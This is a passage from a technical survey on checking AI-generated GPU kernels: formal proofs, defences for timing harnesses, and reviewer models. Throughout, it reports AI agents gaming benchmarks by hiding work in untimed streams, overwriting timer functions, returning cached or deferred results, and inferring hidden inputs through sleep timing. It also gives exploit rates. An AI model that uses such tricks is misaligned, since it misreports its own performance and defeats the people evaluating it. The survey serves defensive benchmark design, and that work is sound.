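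A harness that uses such a tool has to decide what to do when the tool returns no verdict. If it accepts the candidate, it loses the guarantee, and the optimizer gains by writing code that the solver can't handle. If it rejects the candidate, it will also reject many legitimate programs. Ye and colleagues cite a system in which a language model rewrote loops to process several values at once, and Alive2 accepted only 38.2% of that system's test programs.

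### One output position, every input

GPU kernels are harder to prove correct than short pieces of ordinary code because thousands of threads interact and the arrays are very large. In *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026) made the problem smaller with DIRIGO, a system that compares the two programs at one output position for every possible input, whereas an ordinary test compares every output position for one input. For the ReLU kernel, the two expressions at any position would be x and max(x, 0), which differ for any negative x.

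DIRIGO works in four steps:

1. **Trace.** It runs the reference and the candidate and records every PyTorch operation and kernel launch.
2. **Merge.** It matches up their inputs and outputs and removes opening operations that both programs share.
3. **Execute.** It works through the kernel's code with symbols in place of numbers. One symbolic thread stands for many real ones and splits only where the code treats threads differently. The median kernel needs three. This step also exposes races and accesses outside an array.
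4. **Check.** It picks an output position, works back to the inputs that affect it and asks Z3 whether any values would make the two programs disagree.

The method assumes that the input values never determine which instructions run, which memory addresses those instructions use or what shape the arrays have. Every KernelBench task meets this condition, but a candidate might not. For example, GPT-5.5's running-product kernel would violate it because it stops as soon as the product reaches zero.

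Biberstein and colleagues ran DIRIGO on 6,988 kernels from Sakana AI's public archive, all written for KernelBench's short sequences of operations and marked correct by differential testing.

| Result | Kernels | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buggy | 600 | 8.6% |
| Correct at every position checked (at least five) | 3,341 | 47.8% |
| Out of time | 1,175 | 16.8% |
| Not supported | 1,872 | 26.8% |

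DIRIGO found 600 bugs, 97.3% of them within two minutes. An unknown number may remain in the kernels it could not finish or support. Of the bugs it found, 374 were violations of GPU programming rules, such as races, and 226 were wrong results. For each of the 226, DIRIGO produced an input and confirmed the error by running the real programs. It left out another 221 apparent disagreements that it could not confirm this way. The archive contains many near-copies, so the 600 bugs are not all independent mistakes.

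In one buggy kernel, a loop stops one step early and adds 32 numbers instead of 64. Each number is the smallest of 16 random values, so it is nearly always negative, and both the full and the half sum are well below zero. The next operation, GELU, maps such values very close to zero. In 400,000 simulated output positions, the largest difference between the correct and buggy outputs was 0.0005, far below the tolerance of 0.01. More random draws would hardly ever expose this bug, but the solver can choose positive values that expose it.

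Checking a few positions works well if a bug affects most of the output. Of the 226 wrong computations, 218 showed up at the first position DIRIGO tried. But these bugs were probably mostly accidental, and an optimizer trained against DIRIGO could learn to confine its errors to a small part of the output. A kernel that skips 10% of the output would pass a check of five random positions 59% of the time. DIRIGO reduces this risk by starting with corners and positions where the code takes a different path.

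Under DIRIGO's assumptions, only checking every position removes the risk. Biberstein and colleagues completed this check for 1,646 kernels, or 24% of the total. They estimate that the slowest check would take seven years.

### Kernels written together with their proofs

Another approach is to write the kernel in a language that requires a proof of correctness, such as Kuiper. The programmer states what the kernel should compute and adds the facts the verifier needs, and Kuiper translates the verified program into CUDA. Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, used Kuiper to produce verified kernels for all 100 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks (Level 1). Coding agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote almost all of the code.

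For each task, an agent first wrote a kernel and ran it through KernelBench's tests, which take much less work than a proof. It then wrote the specification and the proof, using the verifier's error messages to fix what failed. A person reviewed every result. Much of the effort went into reusable parts, such as a verified way to add up an array. Once the agents had finished one loss function, three others needed only about 60 lines each.

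The proofs cover memory errors, races and the result. For simple operations such as ReLU, they guarantee the exact floating-point answer. (There are 14 such tasks according to the paper's main text, but 22 according to its appendix.) For the rest, including matrix multiplication and softmax, they show that the kernel computes the right formula in real-number arithmetic.

Martínez and Sorensen also examined the tests in the revised KernelBench. Its softmax task has rows of 393,216 numbers, and the correct outputs in each row add up to 1. No output can exceed 0.000007, but the tolerance is 0.0001, so a kernel that writes only zeros passes. A kernel that skipped half of the output also passed, as did one that stored every value one position too late.

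The tests also rejected correct kernels. A textbook matrix multiplication, applied to a matrix and a vector, gave results that differed from PyTorch's by as much as 53.5 because it added about a million terms in a different order. Five other matrix kernels failed because their language uses the faster, less precise TF32 mode by default. All five passed when Martínez and Sorensen switched to full 32-bit precision.

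Martínez and Sorensen describe the verified kernels as not yet competitive with hand-tuned CUDA, but give no speed figures. Verification itself adds no run time, and some earlier Kuiper kernels for matrix multiplication were nearly as fast as Nvidia's own library. But the agents aimed for correctness first, so the experiment doesn't show whether an optimizer can find very fast kernels and also prove them correct.

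### Where the guarantee stops

DIRIGO treats floating-point numbers as real numbers, so it can't detect a kernel whose only fault is imprecision. Most of the Kuiper proofs have the same gap. When Martínez and Sorensen changed the textbook multiplication to use a more careful method of adding, its largest difference from PyTorch fell from 53.5 to about 0.03. Both versions satisfy the same specification, but the more accurate one takes more operations, so an optimizer for speed would choose the other. A harness therefore still needs numerical tests with a sensible tolerance alongside such a proof.

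A proof shows only that a kernel meets its specification, so the specification must itself be correct. Ye and colleagues use the reference implementation as the specification, which avoids having to write one but carries over any fault in the reference. For example, in the KernelBench tasks whose correct output is always zero, a kernel that only writes zeros would pass with a valid proof.

Agents can also avoid the proof. Early in the Kuiper project, they submitted code that just called PyTorch or bypassed the verified kernel. Martínez and Sorensen banned this in writing and scanned the code for commands that tell the verifier to accept a claim without proof. The small programs that connect each kernel to the tests remain unverified, and people have to read them. The proofs also still assume a few technical steps.

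**Software and hardware outside the proof.** The verifier, the compiler and the processor must all behave as the proof assumes. Lopes and colleagues found six bugs in Z3 that could have led it to a false conclusion. Models of GPUs are also incomplete. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) notes that proofs from VerCors, an established verifier for parallel programs, do not cover CUDA behavior that its model leaves out.

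Vedadi Gargary and colleagues consider direct proofs about optimized production kernels impractical, because GPUs change faster than the formal models of them. Their system instead proves a simpler version of the kernel correct and uses bitwise tests to link it to the optimized one. Unlike the proof, the tests don't cover every input. *LARK* (2026) attempts direct proofs, using agents to prove in Lean that low-level kernels are equivalent to PyTorch code. People review its trusted assumptions once, before the agents write any kernels.

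A proof of correctness doesn't show whether code is fast, so LLVM's developers assess correctness and speed separately, according to *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026). They use Alive2 to establish that a change is correct, but may still reject it if it doesn't make programs meaningfully faster.

A kernel that has been proved correct can still be fast only on the timed inputs. For example, a ReLU kernel could scan its input for negative numbers, return the input unchanged if there are none, and compute ReLU otherwise. If the timed inputs are all positive, the kernel runs faster because it never writes any results. Ye and colleagues kept their timing inputs hidden for this reason.

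A speed measurement can be wrong even when nobody interferes with it. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment that timed 500 pairs of identical programs and found an average "speedup" of 1.12, rising to 1.91 in the top 5%. The median speedup across their own 189 functions was also about 1.12. They timed these more carefully, with nine paired runs in alternating order on a single processor core, but the proofs could not show whether a gain of that size was real.

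## Protecting the clock and isolating the candidate

A proof can establish whether a kernel gives the right answer, but the kernel's score also depends on its measured running time. Timing GPU code is harder than timing ordinary code, and an optimizer benefits from any error that makes its candidates look faster. A harness therefore has to guard against both accidental timing errors and exploits.

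### How a harness times a GPU

A program that uses a GPU runs on the computer's ordinary processor, the CPU. To start a kernel, the program puts a launch request in a queue, called a stream, and moves on to its next instruction while the GPU works through the queue. The launching call therefore returns within microseconds, however long the kernel runs. A harness that reads the clock just before and just after the call measures only the time taken to launch the kernel.

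The simplest fix is to synchronize, which makes the CPU wait for the GPU to finish before the harness reads the clock again. Many harnesses use events instead. An event is a marker in the stream, and the GPU records the time when it reaches the marker. The harness puts one event before the kernel and one after it, then subtracts the first time from the second.

*What Irregularity Costs* (2026), which compares three languages for GPU programming, reports that the CPU goes to sleep during a long wait and takes about 130 microseconds to wake up, which distorts short measurements. The delay affected the languages unevenly and made one group of runs in one language look four times too slow. The paper's harness now launches the kernel several times per measurement and divides the total time by the number of launches. It also alternates between the languages, because the GPU's clock speed once rose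 from 1,575 to 2,842 MHz within a single session, which alone could make the language tested last look up to 80% faster.

*KREX* (2026) describes the usual routine as a few untimed warm-up runs, many timed runs, and a summary such as the median. Harnesses often also clear the L2 cache between runs. Otherwise, a run's input may already be in this fast on-chip memory, which keeps recently used data.

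Even careful timing is noisy, and a search for speed will select programs that look faster only because of that noise. Budanaz and colleagues cite a re-evaluation of four benchmarks in which only 6.11% of the programs labelled as fast were significantly faster than the originals when timed again over 30 runs. Their harness, HPCAgent-Bench, records a speedup of 1 unless a statistical test at the 10% level confirms the difference.

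In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write fast kernels, using the measured speedup as its reward. Noise in the reward made training unstable, so they ran each evaluation on a dedicated GPU for 30 minutes, with the reference and the candidate in random order. The harness split the results into seven groups, discarded the evaluation if the group averages differed too much, and otherwise took the median of those averages. A speedup above 3, or more than twice the previous best, also had to be reproduced to within 10% on a second GPU of the same type. These rules filter out random timing errors but don't catch exploits, because an exploit gives the same false time on every GPU.

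### Work outside the timed stream

The KernelBench timing code that the CUDA-L1 team started from recorded both events in the main stream. A program can create more streams, and the GPU can work on several at once. The end event waits only for earlier work in its own stream, so if a candidate puts its computation in another stream, the GPU reaches the end event almost immediately.

In the team's first implementation, 82 of 250 generated programs (32.8%) exploited this, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold. The harness waited for all streams to finish only after recording the end event, so the answers were complete when it compared them and the programs passed the correctness check. Li and colleagues concluded that prompt instructions were not enough and changed the harness so that the main stream waits for the candidate's other streams before the end event is recorded.

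The team reported an average speedup of 3.12 and a median of 1.42 with the finished system. The 32.8% comes from one past training run against a harness with a known loophole, so it is weak evidence of how often current models hide work.

Waiting for the candidate's streams works only if the harness tracks all of them. Synchronizing the whole GPU before taking the end time avoids that problem, and timing several launches per measurement spreads the overhead of the wait across them. But a candidate can hand its work to a background thread on the CPU. The call may then return before the thread has launched anything, so the synchronization has no GPU work to wait for and ends immediately.

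*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from NVIDIA, therefore monitors the number of active threads. A harness can also copy the output as soon as the clock stops and check the copy, so that work finished later does not count.

Finding hidden work by comparing times is less reliable. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined 716 kernel records, most from published collections. One of its guards times a kernel with and without full synchronization and is triggered if the synchronized time is at least three times as long. A kernel could therefore hide almost two thirds of its running time without triggering the guard. The guard also missed the one kernel the researchers built to hide work in a stream.

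The audit found no timing violations in the 716 records, but after that miss, this is weak evidence that none of them exploit streams. The records also differ from the output of a live search, because publishers may already have removed the obvious exploits. For example, the 241 CUDA-L1 records come from a team that had found and fixed a timing flaw of its own. The audit rejected 148 of them for other reasons, mostly for calling library routines where its rules required custom code.

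A candidate can also move work to a different device. In HPCAgent-Bench, two C programs submitted for CPU tasks ran their computation on a GPU that shared memory with the CPU. The measured time would have been accurate, but the score would have compared a GPU with a CPU. The harness flagged both programs, and its sandbox is meant to expose only the device the task targets.

### Answers kept from an earlier run

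A harness runs each candidate many times, first to check its answers and then to time it. If every run uses the same input, a candidate can compute the answer once, store it and return it on later runs. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports implausibly large speedups from agents that did this, and the stored answers passed the correctness check. The researchers responded by adding rules against cheating to every agent's prompt. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) also puts such rules in its prompts, but treats them as guidance and relies on the harness to enforce them.

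To return a stored answer, a candidate has to detect that the input is the same as before. The easiest way is to check the input's address in memory. Some CUDA-L1 programs stored results by address, so a new input at an old address got the old answer. The correctness check missed a few of these stale answers because they were within its tolerance of the right ones.

Copying the input before each run can still leave it at the same address, because the memory manager may reuse the block it has just freed. Lin and colleagues therefore reserve a larger block and shift the input within it by 256 bytes on every run.

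A candidate can instead recognize an input by its contents. When Budanaz and colleagues deliberately weakened their harness by reusing the same inputs, an agent running Qwen3.8-27B wrote a program that looked up its stored result by the address and a few sampled values. The program scored a 5,309-fold speedup, but on new inputs it was 20 times as fast as the original. Shifting the address would have defeated this program, but not one that looked only at the values. HPCAgent-Bench normally rotates through several sets of values while it times a candidate, so the answer from the previous call is wrong for the current one.

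New values help only if the harness also checks answers from the timed runs. Otherwise a candidate can do the work during the correctness check and skip it while the clock is running. Checking every timed output can be expensive, but a random sample is enough. Suppose the harness stores the outputs of 100 timed runs and checks ten of them after the timing is over. A candidate that skips the work on a share f of the runs escapes with a probability of about

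(1 − f)^10.

The candidate has to skip the work on at least half the runs to lower the median time substantially, and it then escapes detection about once in 1,000 attempts. If the harness reports the mean, a candidate that skips the work on a tenth of the runs can lower the reported time by up to 10%, and it escapes detection in 35% of attempts. The median is therefore safer, as long as the candidate can't determine which outputs the harness will check.

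Repeated checking also finds ordinary bugs. One kernel in KernelAudit, exp_sqrt, gave the right answer on its first call and wrong answers on its second and third, with relative errors up to 17.8. But the audit's tests missed a control that returned stale results, because their sequence of calls never triggered the fault.

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* keeps the reference's output in memory until the comparison is over, so that candidates can't pick up the reference's answer from reused memory.

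### Computation put off until the comparison

PyTorch stores arrays of numbers in objects called tensors, and Python lets programmers define variants that hold the inputs and the steps for computing the answer, but not the answer. The computation then happens when the harness compares the object with the reference, after the clock has stopped. Li and colleagues credit GitHub users with spotting this exploit, known as lazy evaluation, during the CUDA-L1 work.

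The defence is to accept only an ordinary tensor that already exists in memory. The CUDA-L1 harness checks that the output belongs to the standard tensor class, is on the right device, and has storage at a valid address. In *CANN Bench*, a benchmark for kernels on Huawei's Ascend AI processors, Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out that the check must require the exact class, since Python's usual type test also accepts subclasses.

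Storage can have a valid address before the right numbers are written to it, so the type check has to be combined with full synchronization.

### Altered timers and separate processes

Many harnesses are Python programs that load the candidate into their own process, where it shares memory with the code that evaluates it. Python lets any code in a process replace functions at runtime. A candidate can therefore replace the function that reads the clock or the one that waits for the GPU, as o3 did in METR's tests.

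KernelAudit records the identity of the main timing functions before it loads a candidate and checks for changes afterwards. This caught both test programs that the researchers had built to tamper with the timer. Lin and colleagues similarly compare memory addresses before and after each run. Such checks stop the simple cases, but code that can reach the timer may also be able to reach the check, and the check misses any function that the candidate restores before the second comparison.

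Moving the clock to a separate process is a stronger defence. The candidate runs in a worker process, while the harness sends it inputs, receives its outputs and reads a clock that the worker can't change. The operating system keeps the two processes' memory separate. The worker's access to files and other programs must also be restricted, or it could alter the harness's code on disk. The measured time now includes communication between the processes, so the harness has to give the candidate enough work that this overhead is small by comparison.

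Starting a new process for each candidate prevents one candidate from affecting the next, but a candidate can still reach the timer if both run in the same process.

Even when a candidate cannot access the clock, the reported time can reveal hidden information. HPCAgent-Bench gives agents only a speedup as their score while they work. In one task, an agent running Qwen3.8-27B submitted programs that slept for a time calculated from the hidden input size and another hidden parameter, so that it could infer both values from the reported speedup. This did not help the agent, because the final grading used different values, and its final program ran about as fast as the original. The harness also scans the source for code that sleeps, reads timers, uses files or loads other code at run time.

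### SOL-ExecBench

SOL-ExecBench combines most of these defences and has the most detailed published count of timing exploits. It contains 235 tasks drawn from 124 AI models and runs on NVIDIA's B200 processor. For each candidate, the harness does the following:

1. A language model reads the source code and looks for known forms of cheating.
2. The harness compiles and runs the candidate in its own process, with a limit of 300 seconds. The reference's answers come from elsewhere.
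3. It checks the outputs on several random inputs. It requires ordinary tensors and rejects unexplained infinities, invalid numbers and outputs that are all zero.
4. It locks the GPU's clock at 1,500 MHz, then makes 10 warm-up runs and 50 timed runs. It does this three times and averages the results.
5. Before each timed run, it overwrites a 256 MB block of memory to clear the L2 cache, copies the inputs and shifts their addresses.
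6. It counts threads, adds synchronization and verifies the timing functions.

The harness also forbids candidates to create streams of their own.

Lin and colleagues used the harness while AI agents wrote fast solutions to serve as the benchmark's baselines. The agents worked in rounds, and each new group could build on all the solutions accepted in the previous round. The automatic checks and the language model together flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5%, which implies a total of about 4,060.

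| Type of exploit | Submissions flagged | Share of all submissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing in lower precision and converting the result back | 259 | 6.4% |
| Altering timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Moving work to an untimed stream | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning a stored output | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other, including background threads and skipping the work after the first check | 29 | 0.7% |
| Total | 589 | 14.5% |

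The largest group, reduced precision, is the most debatable because lower precision does reduce the work, and the clock measures the time correctly. The benchmark allows reduced precision when the input and output use the same number format and the result meets a tight tolerance. Without that group, 330 submissions remain, or about 8%. Of these, 301 belong to the three named kinds that falsify the measured time.

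If the flags are correct, the total is a lower bound on the number of exploits, because it includes only those the checks caught. Lin and colleagues report that new kinds of exploit still appear from time to time. Some submissions contained precompiled machine code stored as text, which a reader of the source can't follow. A missed exploit would be unusually harmful here because later agents could copy it and the fastest accepted solution becomes the baseline. A person therefore reviews every solution before it becomes a new baseline.

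Some flagged programs may have been accidents. One used a CUDA graph, which records kernel launches so that the GPU can replay them with less overhead. PyTorch makes the recording in its own hidden stream, but the program did not launch its kernel on that stream, so the recording was empty. The first pass computed the right answer and left it in the output memory, while every timed replay did nothing and finished almost instantly. A programmer could easily make this mistake, and a harness that erases the output before each timed run would catch it whether or not it was deliberate.

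### Physical floors

All the defences so far target a known way of falsifying the time. Comparing a result with the hardware floor can expose a false time whatever its cause. For any task, this physical floor is

T_min = max(operations / peak compute rate, bytes moved / memory bandwidth).

Suppose a kernel has to read 1 GB of numbers, add 1 to each, and write 1 GB of results. The B200 moves data to and from its main memory at up to 8,000 GB per second, so moving 2 GB takes at least 0.25 milliseconds. The additions take far less time and don't raise this minimum. If the harness reports 0.1 milliseconds, the kernel would have had to move data at 20,000 GB per second, so someone should audit the result before it counts.

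Lin and colleagues calculate floors automatically with SOLAR, a tool that traces the reference program and counts its operations and the data it must move. One of their examples multiplies matrices and adds the result to another array. Moving its data, about 126 MB, takes 0.016 milliseconds. The arithmetic, at 427 operations per byte, takes 0.06 milliseconds, and the floor is the longer of the two times.

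The benchmark then scores a candidate by its position between the floor and a baseline time T_b:

S = (T_b − T_min) / ((T_k − T_min) + (T_b − T_min)),

where T_k is the candidate's time. A candidate that matches the baseline scores 0.5 and one that reaches the floor scores 1. In an average of plain speedups, a single 374-fold result can outweigh a hundred honest ones. Here a candidate can't score more than 1 without going below the floor, and Lin and colleagues treat that as a reason to inspect both the candidate and the floor.

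CANN Bench uses the same formula but doesn't cap scores at 1. The formula is not always well-defined below the floor, although Gao and colleagues describe it that way. With a baseline of 100 microseconds and a floor of 60, a false time of 30 microseconds scores 4, and a time of 20 microseconds causes a division by zero. CANN Bench also sends such cases for review, which has to happen before the scores go into a ranking.

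A time below the floor doesn't prove cheating, because the calculation rests on assumptions that a legitimate kernel can break.

The runtime floor is calculated as if all data comes from main memory. If an earlier run has left the input in the L2 cache, a legitimate kernel can read it faster than main memory allows. Clearing the cache before each run removes most of this effect, though the kernel may still finish before its last results have moved from the cache to main memory. The effect is small for large tasks, since a 100 MB cache can save a 2 GB job at most 5% of its memory traffic.

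SOLAR uses only the shapes of the arrays, so it can't detect when an array is mostly zeros, contains repeated data or can be compressed. Any of these properties may let a correct kernel do less work. Shortcuts that exploit these properties are legitimate only if they still give the right answer when the values change.

**A better algorithm.** A floor based on the reference's operations doesn't apply to a kernel that uses a better algorithm. CUDA-L1 found the same diagonal-matrix shortcut as Sakana AI's system, for a 64-fold speedup. In the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's example of 4096 × 4096 matrices on an H100, the floor for the full multiplication is 0.138 milliseconds. The shortcut only needs to read one matrix and write another, which takes about 0.02 milliseconds, so a legitimate kernel could run almost seven times faster than the floor.

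**A different precision or clock speed.** The peak compute rate depends on the precision. A floor calculated for 32-bit arithmetic will flag a kernel that secretly uses 16 bits, at least if arithmetic is the bottleneck, but one calculated for 16 bits won't. The floor must also use the peak compute rate for the clock speed at which the harness runs the GPU.

Floors are of little use on very small tasks. Moving 1 MB at 8 TB per second takes 0.125 microseconds, but launching a kernel usually takes a few microseconds, so even a kernel that does nothing would take longer than the floor. This is another reason the Stanford lab enlarged its tasks until PyTorch took between 1 and 15 milliseconds.

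Floors require little manual review because they flag so few results. In HPCAgent-Bench, a hardware limit, a second bound on implausible speedups and a source code scan together flagged 54 of 10,633 graded submissions, or 0.5%. This share is much smaller than in SOL-ExecBench, but the two figures aren't comparable because the agents, tasks and definitions differ, and the 54 were candidates for inspection, not confirmed exploits.

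### Timing the whole system or each kernel

Another way to protect the clock is to put it outside the whole program that uses the kernel. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contains 31 tasks built from accepted code changes to PyTorch and to vLLM and SGLang, two systems that run language models for users. The candidate replaces a kernel inside the real system. A client in a separate process then sends requests to a language model and measures how long the first piece of text takes to arrive and how long each later piece takes.

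This design covers several exploits. The client waits for the finished response, so the time it measures includes work in every stream, thread and process that the response depends on. The model uses the kernel's output thousands of times while its internal state keeps changing, so stale outputs soon corrupt the generated text. The client and the accuracy test run outside the candidate's process, so the candidate can't replace their functions. Huang and colleagues argue this from the design and did not attack their own harness or measure an exploit rate.

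They tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. On average, the models produced a kernel that passed all its unit tests on 43.2% of the tasks, but only 18.7% of the tasks counted as successes. To count, a kernel also had to preserve the model's accuracy and run at least 98% as fast as the version that human developers had accepted. Most of the gap comes from ordinary failures.

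In one case, a kernel added partial sums in a varying order and rounded them differently from the original. Each error was tiny, but they built up over dozens of layers and thousands of steps until the model did worse on a test of school mathematics. A tolerance set for the kernel alone would have been unlikely to catch this, because the acceptable error depends on the system around the kernel.

However, one kernel may contribute little to the total time. If a kernel takes up 5% of a request's time, making it 10% faster saves only about 0.5% of the total. Huang and colleagues found that repeated measurements varied by about 1%, so they couldn't have detected such a gain without many more runs. The benefit of an exploit is limited too, since even a kernel that took no time would make the whole system only about 5% faster. End-to-end timing therefore works well for deciding whether to deploy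 a kernel, but its signal is too weak to guide a search through many small improvements.

CANN Bench's harness times each kernel separately with a profiler, a tool that records when each kernel runs on the Ascend processor. This excludes CPU delays, which makes the measurement much more precise for short kernels. But a candidate could hide work from the profiler by running it on the CPU. The harness therefore gives credit for speed only if it can attribute a correct result to the candidate's own kernel on the Ascend processor. It rejects a run if the candidate has interfered with the timer or profiler.

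CANN Bench starts a fresh process for each operation, warms the processor up to a steady speed and clears the cache between timed runs. It can also repeat the correctness check with new values, which would expose a stored answer, but this is optional and the standard ranking leaves it out. A person still needs to review precompiled code. Gao and colleagues describe these defences without reporting how many exploits they stopped, so there is no evidence yet on whether protected profiling works better than SOL-ExecBench's checks.

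All three benchmarks defend against exploits their builders already know about. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) collected 15 exploit strategies from public reports on KernelBench, and 11 of them attack the code that times and checks the candidate.

### The price of protection

The clearest drawback is the loss of legitimate kernels that use several streams. Running independent work in parallel can save time, especially when each piece is too small to fill the GPU. SOL-ExecBench forbids using several streams entirely. Lin and colleagues accept this because the large kernels in language models usually gain little from extra streams, but they acknowledge that candidates may be unable to match a baseline optimized by PyTorch's compiler. CANN Bench restricts such kernels because its software can't yet track all streams reliably. A full synchronization before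 the end time is recorded would keep these kernels eligible, if it could be relied on to cover all their work.

Other protections also distort the comparison. SOL-ExecBench relies on PyTorch's memory manager, which may hold on to memory after the program has released it. This can put kernels written without PyTorch at a disadvantage on tasks that fill more than half of the GPU's memory. Clearing the cache makes runs comparable, but in real use a kernel often reads data that the previous one has just written. A kernel that makes good use of a warm cache may therefore rank too low.

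A harness wastes GPU time if it holds exclusive access for longer than it needs to. In a typical run that *KREX* analyses, startup and compilation took 81% of the time, the correctness check took 10%, and the timed part took 8.5%, or 0.22 of 2.6 seconds. Other jobs on the same GPU can slow down the correctness check but don't change its result, so only the timed part needs the GPU to itself. Careful measurement can also take a long time. At CUDA-L1's 30 minutes per candidate, a search through 1,000 candidates would take 500 GPU hours, so it makes sense to measure only likely winners this carefully.

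Nobody has published a false rejection rate for these timing defences. In KernelAudit, Li and colleagues found that six existing checkers rejected between 5.2% and 12.2% of the 172 kernels that passed the audit. Only one of the six had any timing guards, so those rejections mostly come from other parts of the checks. Measuring how much the stream ban penalizes honest kernels would require timing a set of honest multi-stream kernels once under the ban and once with full synchronization.

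## Models that review the candidate's code

A reviewing model reads the candidate's source code and judges whether the program does the required work. It can catch an exploit that no test input triggers, whereas tests and timers measure only what the program does when it runs.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote one such exploit for a library that selects rows from a table. Selection is much faster when the row numbers are consecutive, but a correct program checks the whole list before using the faster method. The model's version checked only the first, middle and last numbers. Given rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, it found that those three numbers fit a consecutive run and returned rows 0 to 4, with row 3 in place of row 7. The tests were unlikely to catch this because they used consecutive, reversed and random lists, and a random list almost never fits the pattern by chance, but someone reading the code can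 see the fault at once.

A reviewer can also enforce rules that have nothing to do with the output, such as a ban on calling an existing library routine.

### How a reviewer works

The row-selection program comes from GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up real software repositories. Shetty and Jain (2025), in *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, describe HackDetector, the reviewer they added to it. It works as follows:

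1. The model's change to the code first has to pass the correctness and speed tests.
2. The system assembles a case file with the relevant tests, a human expert's solution, the model's solution and a rubric, which defines the difference between a real improvement and an exploit.
3. It asks GPT-5 for a verdict and a reason, K separate times.
4. The majority verdict wins, and the share of verdicts that agree with it becomes the confidence score.

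Voting reduces random errors. If each of five verdicts independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. But the K verdicts all come from one model reading one case file. GPT-5 may misunderstand a piece of code every time it reads it, in which case the system records a wrong verdict with 100% confidence.

Having several judges vote can't correct a bad rubric either. In Zhang and colleagues' audit of 453 kernels, both judges wrongly flagged two kernels that were specialized for one shape. The benchmark allows such specialization, but the judges' instructions were to consider whether a kernel was correct for arbitrary inputs, "not just the specific shapes" in the test.

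Some cases are hard to settle with any rubric. In another GSO task, GPT-5 sped up the exponential function for 16-bit numbers by storing the answers for all 65,536 inputs. Every stored answer is correct, so the table on its own is a legitimate optimization. HackDetector's developers still count the change as an exploit because it speeds up only the case that some tests use and replaces a standard function with one that lacks some of the normal features.

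Some reviewer models have tools as well as the source, so they can compile, run or measure the candidate. Humans then audit the models' verdicts. Reading the flagged candidates shows how many flags are wrong, but estimating the share of missed exploits also requires reading a random sample of the unflagged candidates, which is more work and less common.

### What HackDetector found

In November 2025, Shetty and Jain reported that on average 30% of a model's solutions were exploits. Exploits that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of attempts, so the tests had stopped about two fifths of the exploits. For OpenAI's o3, the share that passed the tests reached 30%. (The post's summary also says "up to 30%", which fits the figure for o3 better than the average.)

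GSO counts a task as solved only if the solution achieves at least 95% of the human expert's speedup. This requirement reduced the exploit rate to 1–5%, because most of the tricks were too crude to reach that speedup. The ReLU kernel, by contrast, skipped the work and ran far faster than any program that did it. Removing the remaining exploits still dropped o3 from second place to sixth.

These models, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the best, and so is the judge. The rates also depend on the judge's accuracy, which the post doesn't report. Shetty and Jain tuned the system by checking hundreds of detected exploits by hand. This is a good way to reduce false positives, but it can't reveal exploits the judge never flagged.

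### Measured accuracy

Gabor and colleagues compared model judges, hidden tests and file-edit detection in EvilGenie, using 154 hard problems from programming contests. Nine of the problems were ambiguous, usually because the tests accepted only one of several right answers. Each agent could read and edit the visible tests, but up to 30% of the tests were hidden.

Seven models judged the 308 solutions written by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. On the 290 solutions to clear problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest solution. On the 18 solutions to ambiguous problems, every judge made three or four errors. The set contained only about a dozen exploits, too few to rank the better judges. People reviewed only 27 problems, mostly ones that some detector had flagged, and an exploit that every detector missed would count as honest.

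Hidden tests added little to model review. Across three agents, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were exploits, three were shortcuts that worked on many inputs but not all, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three more of Claude's shortcuts passed every test, including the hidden ones. Using hidden tests to detect cheating would therefore have flagged four honest attempts and missed three shortcuts. The tests worked better as a correctness check, since none of the 14 solutions was acceptable.

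The file-edit detector mostly caught Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, deleting the test script after its solution had passed. Those solutions were correct, and Gabor and colleagues attribute the deletions to training that taught the model to clean up after itself.

Contest solutions are easy to review because they are short and have a clear purpose. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents a harder test, built from 517 records of software engineering sessions, 249 of them honest. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the records, with instructions to make the exploits subtle, and three engineers checked them. The test scores judges by an average of F1 scores, which penalizes both missed exploits and false accusations. Random guessing would score about 50% on a set split this evenly. GPT-5.2, the best judge in January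 2026, scored 45% when it saw one record at a time and 63% when it could compare several.

The judges did worst on exploits that a reader can recognize only by understanding the task's purpose. Human reviewers recognized those about as well as exploits visible in the form of the code. Newer models may well do better, but the gap between the two studies suggests that a judge's accuracy on short programs is weak evidence of its accuracy on long ones.

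For GPU kernels, the clearest accuracy figures come from robust-kbench, the harness that Lange and colleagues built after the failure of the AI CUDA Engineer. Three model verifiers read each kernel before it runs, one checking for compilation errors, one for memory errors and one for wrong numerical results. Another model iteratively improved each verifier's prompt using a set of 30 kernels, half of them faulty.

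| Verifier | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Compilation | 82% |
| Memory access | 80% |
| Numerical correctness | 73% |

Guessing would be right half the time. The 73% comes from only 30 kernels, so its margin of error is about 16 percentage points, and results on the kernels used for tuning tend to be optimistic. Lange and colleagues report that the prompts also worked on about 20 new kernels.

A verifier this weak could not replace tests, but it can save time by filtering kernels before they are tested. For each batch of eight proposed kernels, the system runs only the four that the verifiers rate highest. This raised the share of valid kernels among those it ran from 55–70% to 80–85%. If a bad kernel gets through, the hardware test still rejects it. The system can also lose good kernels, because it discards half of every batch even when all eight are correct. These verifiers check for mistakes,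 so their accuracy doesn't measure how well they would detect deliberate exploits.

### Telling the reviewer how much work to expect

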